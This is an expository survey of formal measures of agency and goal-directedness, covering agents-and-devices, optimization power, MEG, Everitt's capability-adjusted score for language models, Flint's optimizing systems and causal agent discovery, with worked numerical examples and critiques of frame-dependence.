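The difference matters when researchers look for clusters. If one description beats the other by only 0.1 units per step, the odds in its favour after 100 steps are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. With long enough records, nearly every system will have a probability close to 0 or 1, even if the systems themselves vary smoothly. A plot of these probabilities would show two separate groups, but they would come from the amount of data and a formula that allows only two categories.

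### Stones, thermostats and Go networks

Orseau and colleagues also discuss three examples informally, without calculating probabilities. In one, a falling stone is a device because Newton's laws predict its path directly. Describing the stone as wanting to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola when thrown.

A thermostat is near the boundary because both of its descriptions are short. It can be described as a device that starts heating when the temperature falls below a target, or as an agent that tries to keep the temperature close to that target. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour, so P(agent) depends only on their prior weights, however long the thermostat is observed. If each extra bit of description halves the weight, and the agent description is one bit longer, P(agent) stays at one third. A value near one half can therefore reflect two descriptions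 that fit equally well rather than a system that is half an agent.

Dennett imagines improving the thermostat step by step, giving it an eye that recognizes shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. He argues that with these changes its internal states come to be about heat and about this particular room. Each addition would also lengthen the list of rules in the device description but leave the goal much the same, so the agent description would gain an advantage.

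The third example is the network from AlphaGo, an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, playing without tree search. A mechanical description of this purely reactive network consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network can therefore count as an agent whether or not it compares moves internally, whereas its status under the 2019 definition depends on whether it does. A lookup table that stored the same moves would behave identically, so it would also count as an agent under this test.

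Applying the formula to Go would be much harder than the short description suggests, because calculating M_g requires knowing which moves are best in each position. A computer can work this out for a small grid, but nobody can for full-size Go. Researchers would have to use a strong program's judgement instead, so their result would depend on the program they chose.

### Priors and the interpreter problem

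Prior weights matter most when the record is short. In the corridor example, if the list contains 100 possible goals instead of four, and none of the new ones lies ahead of the object, M_g falls to about 1/1,000 and P(agent) drops from 85 to 18 percent. In a longer corridor, the two descriptions would be equally probable after 22 steps, and the agent description would be more probable after that. A description with a low prior weight starts at a fixed disadvantage, which further evidence can outweigh if that description keeps predicting better than the other.

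Researchers could avoid choosing models by hand if they included every possible program. Orseau and colleagues consider Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. The problem is that the device mixture then contains every computable rule for turning inputs into outputs, including the rules that agents follow. One of those programs is an interpreter, which takes a description of a goal, works out the best action and outputs it. If the interpreter is c bits long, an agent whose goal takes ℓ bits to describe also appears among the devices, as a program of about ℓ + c bits.

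If goals have the same kind of prior, the device mixture gives any path at least 2^−c times the probability that the agent mixture gives it, where c is the interpreter's length in bits. The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed 2^c to 1. With a 10-bit interpreter, the limit would be 1,024 to 1, however long anyone watched. A realistic interpreter would be much longer, so the limit would be much higher, but the interpreter's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planning command, the interpreter could be so short that the odds would barely favour an agent over a device, even for a system that pursued its goal perfectly.

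A device can also be redescribed as an agent. The paper's general framework lets a goal assign value to whole histories of inputs and outputs, so a goal can reward doing exactly what a given rule table dictates. A device that moves in circles can then be described as an agent whose goal is to circle. The grid world avoided this because it allowed only four goals. Its decisive results therefore depended on the limits the researchers placed on both the agent models and the device models.

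Orseau and colleagues suggest the speed prior as a partial remedy for the interpreter problem. It penalizes programs for running time as well as length, so a device that contains a planner is penalized for the time its planning takes. But their agent models carry no penalty for planning, and they warn that everything might then look like an agent. One correction they suggest is to lower the weight of a goal described in ℓ bits from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. For a 10-bit goal, this divides the odds in favour of an agent by 1,024, enough to overturn a result of 940 to 1. They don't derive the size of the correction from any principle. They also mention priors based on an observer's own knowledge and computing power, which fits their view that the resulting probability is subjective.

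Millhouse (2021) tries to make Dennett's criterion less dependent on the observer. He measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as an instance of a pattern, and argues that a short program can compute the interpretation when the system fits the pattern well. This would count against far-fetched interpretations that need a long program. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so observers who prefer different languages could disagree about close cases.

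## Scoring how goal-directed a system's behaviour is

Three other measures give an amount instead of the probability that a system is an agent. One scores how rare a system's result is, another how well a goal predicts its choices, and the third how much of its ability it uses. All three depend on choices that the person measuring has to make first.

### Optimization power

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure called optimization power. To calculate it, one lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by some preference, and finds the share that are at least as good as the outcome the system reached. The score in bits is −log₂ of that share. A system that reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, because the share is 1/1,024, or 2^−10. If it reaches the 32nd best, the share is 1/32 and the score is 5 bits. Each extra bit means the share is half as large.

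Calculating optimization power requires only a ranking of outcomes, without deciding how much better one is than another. But a single result can score highly by luck. The winner of a lottery with about a million tickets scores 20 bits without having steered anything. The score also depends on which outcomes are listed. A bottle cap scores very well if the list includes every puddle the bottle's water could have formed, so optimization power has the same weakness as other tests based on effects.

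### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a pattern of choices instead of a single result. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, builds on Dennett's intentional stance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which of the system's actions count as decisions, and choose a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.
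2. For every level of average utility that the system could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. These policies are noisy pursuers of the goal, from hopeless to perfect.
3. Find the noisy pursuer that best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a guesser who gives every option the same probability.

In symbols,

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

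Here π is the system's policy, π′ is a noisy pursuer of the utility function U, D is a decision, Pa_D is what the system observes before making it, and |D| is the number of options. E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour. For a single decision, a noisy pursuer chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(β × utility). If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best option more reliably.

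In the paper's main example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees the cheese and moves left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1, and missing it −1.

| Chance of choosing the cheese side | Best-fitting β | MEG | Average optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.53 bits | 0.9 bits |
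| 1 | Infinite | 1 bit | 1 bit |

For the mouse in the middle row, the best noisy pursuer also chooses the cheese side 90 percent of the time. When the mouse goes to the cheese, this prediction beats a coin flip by log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. When the mouse goes the wrong way, the prediction is worse than a coin flip by 2.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms. Their mouse succeeds 80 percent of the time and scores 0.19, while a perfect mouse scores 0.69. Dividing by ln 2 converts these scores to 0.28 bits and 1 bit, consistent with the table.

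Optimization power is 1 bit when the mouse gets the cheese and 0 bits when it doesn't, so a mouse that moves at random averages half a bit, while its MEG is 0. However, a mouse that avoids the cheese 90 percent of the time has a MEG of 0.53 bits, the same as one that gets it 90 percent of the time, because a negative β predicts avoidance as well as a positive β predicts pursuit. The paper suggests making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, for readers who want to treat avoidance as the opposite of pursuit.

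MEG also adds up over decisions. A mouse that always chooses correctly scores 10 bits over ten two-way forks, and one that chooses correctly 90 percent of the time scores 10.6 bits over twenty. The total measures how much evidence the behaviour provides that the system isn't choosing at random, so comparing how strongly systems pursue goals across different tasks requires dividing it by the number of decisions or by the highest possible score.

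MEG is more generous than the agents-and-devices test because it compares a system's behaviour with random choice rather than with a device description. A thermostat that always turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one gets the highest possible score for keeping the temperature near its target, and so does a lookup table with the same entries.

### Choosing the candidate goals and the baseline

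Researchers often don't know what a system might be pursuing, so the unknown-utility version of MEG calculates the score for every utility function in a class and keeps the highest. If the class contains every utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three candidates: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or doesn't care.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent must get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. For the unknown-utility version, a small neural network supplied the candidate goals. The researchers then enlarged the goal area from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time, using natural logarithms.

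| Squares in the goal | Score for the stated goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the stated goal mostly falls as the goal gets bigger, because a bigger goal is easier to reach and reaching it is weaker evidence of pursuit. The best goal found keeps a high score because the policy always heads for the nearest squares, and a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the stated goal does. In the first row, the best goal found scores lower than the stated one because the search can miss the best candidate. The search therefore gives only a lower bound on the highest score any candidate goal could get.

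The score also depends on the kind of noise assumed. For the one-square goal, a policy that pursued the goal in nine moves out of ten and otherwise moved at random scored only 2.4 for the stated goal, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy. This is probably because serious errors are rarer than harmless ones in MEG's noise model, whereas this policy's random moves took no account of the cliff. The agents in the earlier grid-world test made errors at a constant rate, which would have fitted this policy better.

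A class of candidate utility functions can be too narrow or too wide. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 if the candidates concern only cheese, but 1 bit if they include being on the left. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if its own actions count as outcomes, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

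The analyst also chooses the baseline. If the analyst lists two more moves that the mouse could make but never does, a perfect mouse's score rises from 1 bit to 2 even though its behaviour hasn't changed, because random guessing is right less often among four options than among two.

### Inability and lack of a goal

A mouse that can't smell or see the cheese may search for it as hard as it can and still score 0 on MEG. A score of 0 can therefore mean either that a system lacks the goal or that it lacks the ability to achieve it.

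The same problem affects scores for language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. They measured the share of its moves that an optimal policy would also have made. This share fell as the grids became larger and more crowded with walls, although the instructions gave the model the same goal. The fall more plausibly reflects limited skill than weaker goal-directedness.

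Other errors in the experiment did follow a pattern. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. An analyst who considered only the exit as a possible goal would have counted the detours as noise.

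Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove ability from the score. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance)

where achievable performance is the best that a system with the same measured abilities could do. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm and its abilities would allow 17 cm, GD is 1/2. A weak model can score 1 by doing its best, and a strong one can score low by making little effort.

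Each block in their experiments was between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10 percent, so it needed several readings for a good estimate. There were four tasks:

- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
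- Plan and execute: do the same division and then build the towers, while 20 percent of actions go wrong and irrelevant text sometimes appears.
- Combined: do all of this without being told the heights.

To find out what a model could achieve, the researchers tested its abilities one at a time. In one run, they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash only for the height of a block. It took three readings, averaged them and answered 9.26 cm, when the true height was 9.46 cm. The researchers collected such errors over many runs. In a simulation, they then added randomly drawn errors to the true heights and had the simulated model choose the two blocks that looked tallest. They took the average result over 10,000 simulations as the performance the model could achieve.

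They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, but most models fell short of it, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan.

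To check whether long conversations alone had made the models worse, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one within a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, so length doesn't explain most of the shortfall. In a separate test, encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

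The correction works only if a model tries harder on the small tests than on the large task. A model that made little effort on both would seem to have low ability and could score close to 1. A model that doesn't see how to combine the steps would score low because it planned poorly, although Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. Developers may also have trained a model to finish quickly or write briefly, so a low score could mean that it is pursuing one of those goals instead of the one in the prompt.

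The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers measured how many readings a model took and how persistently it rebuilt a falling tower. This is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting property of each model. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing such a property would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

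### Can any such score be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a score can measure only how well a system fits the model researchers have chosen for it, not an underlying property of the system. They support this with variations on the example of the mouse and the cheese.

In one variation there is no cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering about. In another, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. MEG gives both a score of 0, because a system that cannot affect a utility function scores 0 for it, as MacDermott and colleagues proved. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but object that 0 is also the highest score available when there is no cheese, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards cheese. That is true, but a score of 0 only means that the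 behaviour gives no evidence of the goal, and the mouse may still want cheese.

A third variation replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on how one formalizes the situation. But if both moves have the same utility, every noisy pursuer chooses between them at random, so MEG is again 0. The verdict changes only if the utility function includes something the mouse can affect, such as how soon it falls in. They also suggest that a correction for ability could handle such cases, but the formula for GD is undefined here, because achievable and random performance are equal and the ratio becomes 0/0.

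Their objection about the level of detail in a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese or just food. If cheddar is the only food in the grid, all four goals predict its path equally well and get the same score. An experimenter can separate some of them, for example by swapping the cheddar for brie, but there are always finer distinctions that nobody has tested. MEG cannot determine which goals to include as candidates, and in CliffWorld a narrower goal scored higher than the one the designers had in mind.

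This makes the score relative to the chosen decisions, options and utility function, but not subjective. Two laboratories that agree on all three will calculate the same MEG for the same policy. However, they cannot say how goal-directed a system is without naming at least one candidate goal.

The last variation puts two mice in the grid, each able to respond to the other. If they compete, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory can sometimes solve this circular problem, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If one mouse has fixed habits, an analyst can treat it as part of the surroundings and score the other as usual. If both keep adapting, neither MEG nor GD is practical to use. This limits where the measures apply, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure, because a quantity can be objective and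 still take too much computation to calculate.

Rajcic and Søgaard still accept the measures as tools for suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents.

### What a known goal leaves open

Even someone who knows a system's goal perfectly may not be able to predict its behaviour in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an AI that always chooses the action it expects to be best, and whose expectations are correct in the setting where people have observed it.

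In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B with the goal of making patients healthy. Patients fall into five equally common types, two of which have a certain blood pressure. A cures one of these two types and B cures both. The AI then has to treat people who take a second drug that gives everyone this blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond to A or B under these conditions.

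The two familiar types give B an advantage of one patient in five, or 0.2. The other three could raise or lower this by up to 0.6, depending on how the AI expects them to respond, so B's expected advantage lies between −0.4 and 0.8. An AI that expects −0.4 will choose A, and one that expects 0.8 will choose B, although both have behaved identically until now. If 90 percent of patients had already had this blood pressure, and their responses had given B an advantage of 0.3 across all patients, the range would be 0.2 to 0.4 and observers could rule out A.

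Records from several settings narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that something about its patients has changed, and not how, observers cannot rule out any decision, however much they have recorded. Uncertainty about the goal makes the problem worse. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, and that idea agrees with the official measure in at least 90 percent of the cases the measure counts as healthy, the guaranteed lower limit on B's advantage drops from −0.4 to −0.64. If nobody knows how the AI's idea relates to the official measure, the limit drops to −1, which gives no information.

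Systems that score high for goal-directedness in one setting can make opposite choices in another. MacDermott and colleagues similarly point out that a MEG score applies only to the situations in which it was measured. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

### Continuous scores and continuous phenomena

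MacDermott and colleagues prefer a continuous measure to a yes-or-no test because it fits the view that agency comes in degrees. But they built the scale to be continuous, so its intermediate values are not evidence that agency comes in degrees. A ruler's scale is also continuous, but the diameters of American pennies and quarters measured with it fall into two groups, at about 19 and 24 millimetres.

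The eight language models are too few to show whether trained systems fall into groups. Systems that work differently can also get the same score. For example, a route planner running A* and a lookup table of its routes score the same on a map that never changes.

An intermediate score doesn't always come from an intermediate system either. The mouse that scores 0.53 bits might make a mistake one time in ten every day. Or it might go straight to the cheese on eight days out of ten and wander at random on the other two, which also gives it the cheese 90 percent of the time. In the second case, scoring each day separately would give 1 bit on most days and 0 on the rest.

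## Testing how a system responds to disturbance and changed consequences

A route planner running A* behaves differently from a lookup table of its routes only when something changes, such as a road closing. Researchers can therefore learn more about a system by interfering with it than by watching it. They can disturb the system on its way to an outcome and see whether it still gets there, or change what its actions do and see whether it acts differently.

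### Returning to a target

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A configuration is an arrangement of all the system's parts. To apply the definition, a researcher has to do four things:

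1. Choose a physical system that includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it.
2. Choose a target set.
3. Start the system from many configurations and record which ones lead to the target. These make up the basin, which must be much larger than the target set.
4. Disturb the system while it is running, and record which kinds of disturbance it recovers from and how large they can be.

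One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It looks for the number x that minimizes (x² − 2)². The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), so with a step size of 0.05 (larger than his, to keep the example short) each step replaces x with

x × (1.4 − 0.2x²)

Starting from 1, the estimate moves to 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393, and reaches 1.414 after six steps. If someone overwrites it with 0.5 after the second step, the program continues through 0.675, 0.883 and 1.099, and reaches 1.414 after ten steps in total. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable in the middle of a calculation.

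The basin for 1.414 includes every starting value between 0 and about 2.65, but not 3 or 4. From 3, the next step overshoots to −1.2 and the estimate settles at −1.414, which is also a square root of 2 but a different target. From 4, the estimate jumps to −7.2, then to about 65, and never settles. The program also tolerates changes only to its estimate, and a change to its instructions could easily break it.

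The same procedure applies to physical systems.

| System | Target | Recovers from | Does not recover from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Ball at the bottom | A push that keeps it in the bowl | A push over the rim, or a barrier |
| Tree | A fully grown tree | Loss of leaves or branches, or even a cut through the trunk | Death of the whole tree |
| House-building crew | A house that matches the blueprint | Someone moving materials or removing walls overnight | Loss of the crew or the materials |
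| Capped bottle of water | Water inside the bottle | No loss of water | Any water ending up outside |

For the crew, Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing the builders, their food, a power source, the materials and the blueprint. The bottle cap, which counted as an optimizer under the older test based on effects, fails here because its basin is no larger than its target. Including starting points with water outside the bottle wouldn't help, because that water has no tendency to go back in. A cap that let water molecules in but not out would pass.

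### Degrees of robustness

Flint also imagines giving the ball a robot assistant programmed to get it to the bottom. The robot could lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. He concludes that systems lie on a "continuous gradient of increasing robustness to perturbations", with no sharp division between those that optimize and those that don't.

His examples fit several scales better than a single one. The robot makes the system more robust to barriers but also adds a weakness, since changing a single bit in its memory might disable it. A tree can survive a cut through its trunk, and a self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another position on the road. Neither tolerates everything the other does, so ranking them requires deciding which disturbances matter most.

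The width of the basin is also hard to quantify. For example, a program that sets an 8-bit variable to zero maps 256 starting values to one target. If the variable has 64 bits, the program maps about 18 quintillion starting values to one target. The second basin is vastly larger, but the task is no harder. Comparing basins therefore requires some agreed way of counting configurations.

### Objections to the disturbance test

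In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from a range of starting points. Flint acknowledges that his definition is very close to this concept. A reviewer of the essay argued that the two are the same, and that the requirement to withstand disturbance adds nothing, because a system that is still within that range after a disturbance will still reach the target. The reviewer pointed out that spreading bacteria and runaway global warming would then count as optimization, although the dangers they pose need different remedies from those posed by AI. The reviewer held that an agent must also learn, so that it can reach its goal in many environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

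*Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, accepts that attractors are optimizers and treats agents as a more interesting class within them. This is consistent, but it means that a researcher learns little about a system from the fact that it passes the test. A ball in a bowl passes, and so would the pendulum that Ernest Nagel deliberately excluded from his account of goal-directed systems. Researchers can learn more from a record of what a system recovers from than from whether it passes.

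A program that reaches its answer in one go can meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer and still be unable to recover from a disturbance. For example, a program can minimize (x² − 2)² by algebra. It finds the three points where the slope is zero (0, √2 and −√2), scores each one and returns one with the lowest score. It meets the definition because it compares options by an explicit criterion. But it has no running estimate that moves towards the answer, and overwriting one of its intermediate results would usually spoil the output. Flint similarly excludes a neural network that recognizes faces in a single pass.

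The definition also drops the distinction between the optimizer and what it optimizes. That distinction is easy to draw for a robot that moves a vase but not for a tree, because every cell has its own copy of the DNA and the whole tree gathers the energy and water for growth. Flint compares asking whether someone's liver is an optimizer to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. He thinks such questions don't always have answers, and that one should ask about the whole system instead.

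This is inconvenient for anyone judging a trained model, because the model is only one part of a larger system. They can compare the system with and without the model, as in the example of the ball and the robot. But an accounting program would do well in that comparison, because it and an accountant form a system that finds and corrects errors in the books. The comparison measures how much a component contributes but doesn't show whether it pursues anything.

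### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test that does single out the agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They argue that the agents-and-devices test could mistake this rock for an agent because the test considers only what a system actually does.

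Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. It can't see the cheese before it moves, so it has to rely on experience.

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If the experimenters change q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, these figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left. It should do the same if they instead change p to 0.25, so that the ice usually carries it the wrong way.

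To describe such changes, the method gives every ordinary variable a partner called a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for X is the slipperiness p, for U it is the location probability q, and for D it is the mouse's decision rule. Moving the cheese in every trial changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn from the results. It has no chance to adapt when the cheese is moved in a single trial, which changes an ordinary variable. The test checks whether the decision rule responds to changes in the other mechanisms.

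The algorithm recovers the structure in four steps:

1. Hold all the variables fixed except two. Vary one of the two and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, check whether the response survives when the variable at the start of the arrow no longer affects anything else. If it does, the system cares about that variable for its own sake.
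3. Check whether the response disappears when the variable at the end of the arrow no longer affects anything. If it does, that variable was responding because of its consequences.
4. Where an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its start a utility and the variable at its end a decision. Everything else is a chance variable.

In the example, the mouse's rule responds to both p and q, so step 1 draws an arrow to the rule from each. The arrow from q passes both checks. Utility affects nothing further, so step 2 has nothing to cut off, and if the mouse's choice no longer moved it anywhere, it would have no reason to respond to where the cheese was. The arrow from p fails step 2, because the mouse would stop responding to the ice if it got the cheese equally often wherever it stood. Its position therefore matters only as a means of getting the cheese. The algorithm correctly labels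 D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the right structure if agents always respond optimally to a change, do not switch between equally good rules without a reason, and make decisions that affect their own utilities. They also assume that the experimenters can set every mechanism as they like. If a person and a robot assistant share a utility, one of these assumptions fails, and the algorithm merges the two into a single agent.

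### Where the yes-or-no answer comes from

The algorithm draws an arrow if the decision rule differs between any two settings of a mechanism, and it does not distinguish weak responses from strong ones. This suits an ideal mouse, whose behaviour changes abruptly. The advantage of choosing right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 in the original setting. As p falls from 0.75 towards 0.5, the advantage shrinks to zero, but the mouse keeps choosing right and switches to left only when p drops below 0.5.

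An experimenter who compared only p = 0.75 and p = 0.6 would find no response to the ice, so the result depends on testing a wide enough range of changes. Real animals would also adapt slowly and imperfectly. A mouse that changed its choice in one trial out of a hundred would still count as adapting if the experimenters ran enough trials to detect it. The yes-or-no answer therefore comes partly from the method, as did the clean separation between agents and devices in the grid world.

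*Agency from a causal perspective*, a 2023 essay on the same approach, says that adaptation comes in degrees. It cites Daniel Dennett's distinction between Darwinian creatures, which adapt by natural selection, Skinnerian ones, which learn from reward and punishment, Popperian ones, which try out actions in their heads first, and Gregorian ones, which also use tools and ideas they get from others. All of them would pass the test if the experimenters waited long enough, but a Popperian creature can respond to a change in consequences before making any mistakes, while a Skinnerian creature has to make some first and a Darwinian population needs generations.

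### Whether training and evolution count

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat therefore fails the causal test, although it passes Flint's test because in normal conditions it brings the room back to the right temperature after a disturbance. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was hot. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

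The same goes for many trained models. In reinforcement learning, a training process adjusts a model's policy so that its actions earn more reward. When training ends, developers usually freeze the policy. If its actions later have different effects, the policy doesn't change, so in general it isn't an agent by this definition. The training process and the policy together are an agent, because retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. Likewise, a flower can't change colour when a different insect becomes its main pollinator, but natural selection might change the colour over many generations.

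Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Including that process also makes the class of agents very large. A bottle cap plus its designer passes the test, and so does the rock in the pipe if a plumber chose it for its size. The result is therefore useful only if testers say what they included. A company should leave out training if it wants to know whether a deployed model will adapt by itself, and include it if it wants to know how the next version will respond.

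Even a frozen system can be hard to classify, because two different descriptions can fit the same program. A route planner running A* never changes its program, but it chooses a new route when it learns that a road is closed. If the map counts as something the planner observes, its policy is a fixed rule from maps to routes, and that rule has not changed. If the closure counts as a change to how driving affects the car's position, the planner has adapted to it.

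### How the variables affect the result

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer made from it, and the correctness of the thermometer's readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision. Leaving out correctness instead keeps the blueprint as the decision and makes the thermometer the utility. Each version reasonably describes someone making a thermometer to get correct readings.

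In this example, the choice of model changes what the parts are called, but all three models contain an agent. In another example, it changes the number of agents. Some reinforcement learning systems consist of a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which picks the action the critic rates highest. A detailed model contains two agents, because the actor aims to pick the action the critic rates highest and the critic aims to predict accurately. A coarser model contains one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

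These choices can affect a safety analysis. Modeling the critic as an agent but the actor as a mere mechanism would imply that the system is not trying to influence its reward, although in practice it is. Kenton wrote in an online comment that he expects a system modeled as having at least one agent to still have at least one when the variables are made coarser, but that he has no results on this. The paper warns that the level of detail may affect whether the method finds any agents.

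### The argument that agency is frame-dependent

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like these, which together they call a reference frame. They start from a definition with four conditions. A system must be separate from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adjust its behaviour in pursuit of them. They then argue that each condition depends on a choice:

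1. Someone has to choose the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. For an AI system, one could draw the line around a whole neural network or around only its last few layers, and the best policy can differ between the two.
2. Someone has to choose the causal variables. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, while a wall does not seem to be the source of its collapse under a wrecking ball. But Kenton and colleagues' method can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.
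3. Someone has to decide which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can be described as wanting exactly that. A goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour at all.
4. Someone has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adjusting. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs looks adaptive, but it is also a fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same input.

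They conclude that agency, which combines the four conditions, depends on the frame as well.

This conclusion does not follow from the premises. The second premise is only that the choice of variables makes a difference in some cases, and the fourth is that it does so for "many" systems. Some systems, perhaps including people, could still count as agents in every reasonable frame. A combination of frame-dependent quantities can also be independent of the frame. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about the distance and the time between two events, but they agree on a certain combination of the two. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a formal proof nor a mathematical definition of a reference frame.

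The best reply accepts the conclusion but denies that it makes agency less real. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track, and both figures are objectively correct. Similarly, it can be a fact that a thermostat adapts relative to a boundary that includes its designers but not relative to one that excludes them. Two people who state their boundaries can agree on both facts and on what each experiment would show.

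The comparison with velocity shows that a frame-dependent property can be real, but it doesn't establish that agency is like velocity in this respect. Physicists have a rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, and their laws hold equally well in both, but nobody has such a rule for agency.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument requires. They also suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. The goal that values every outcome equally would do badly by that standard, because it is consistent with any behaviour and so can't predict which will occur. If some frames consistently predict better than others, choosing between them is no more arbitrary than choosing between two theories.

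*Agency in Physics* (2020) makes agency depend more on the observer, arguing that it is a way of describing events that ignores some of the physical links between them. When a piston compresses a gas, a physicist may say that an agent pushed the piston and leave out what caused the push, though wind could have done the same work. On this account, the agent is the system whose causes the description leaves out. The causal test, by contrast, identifies a decision by examining what the decision rule responds to.

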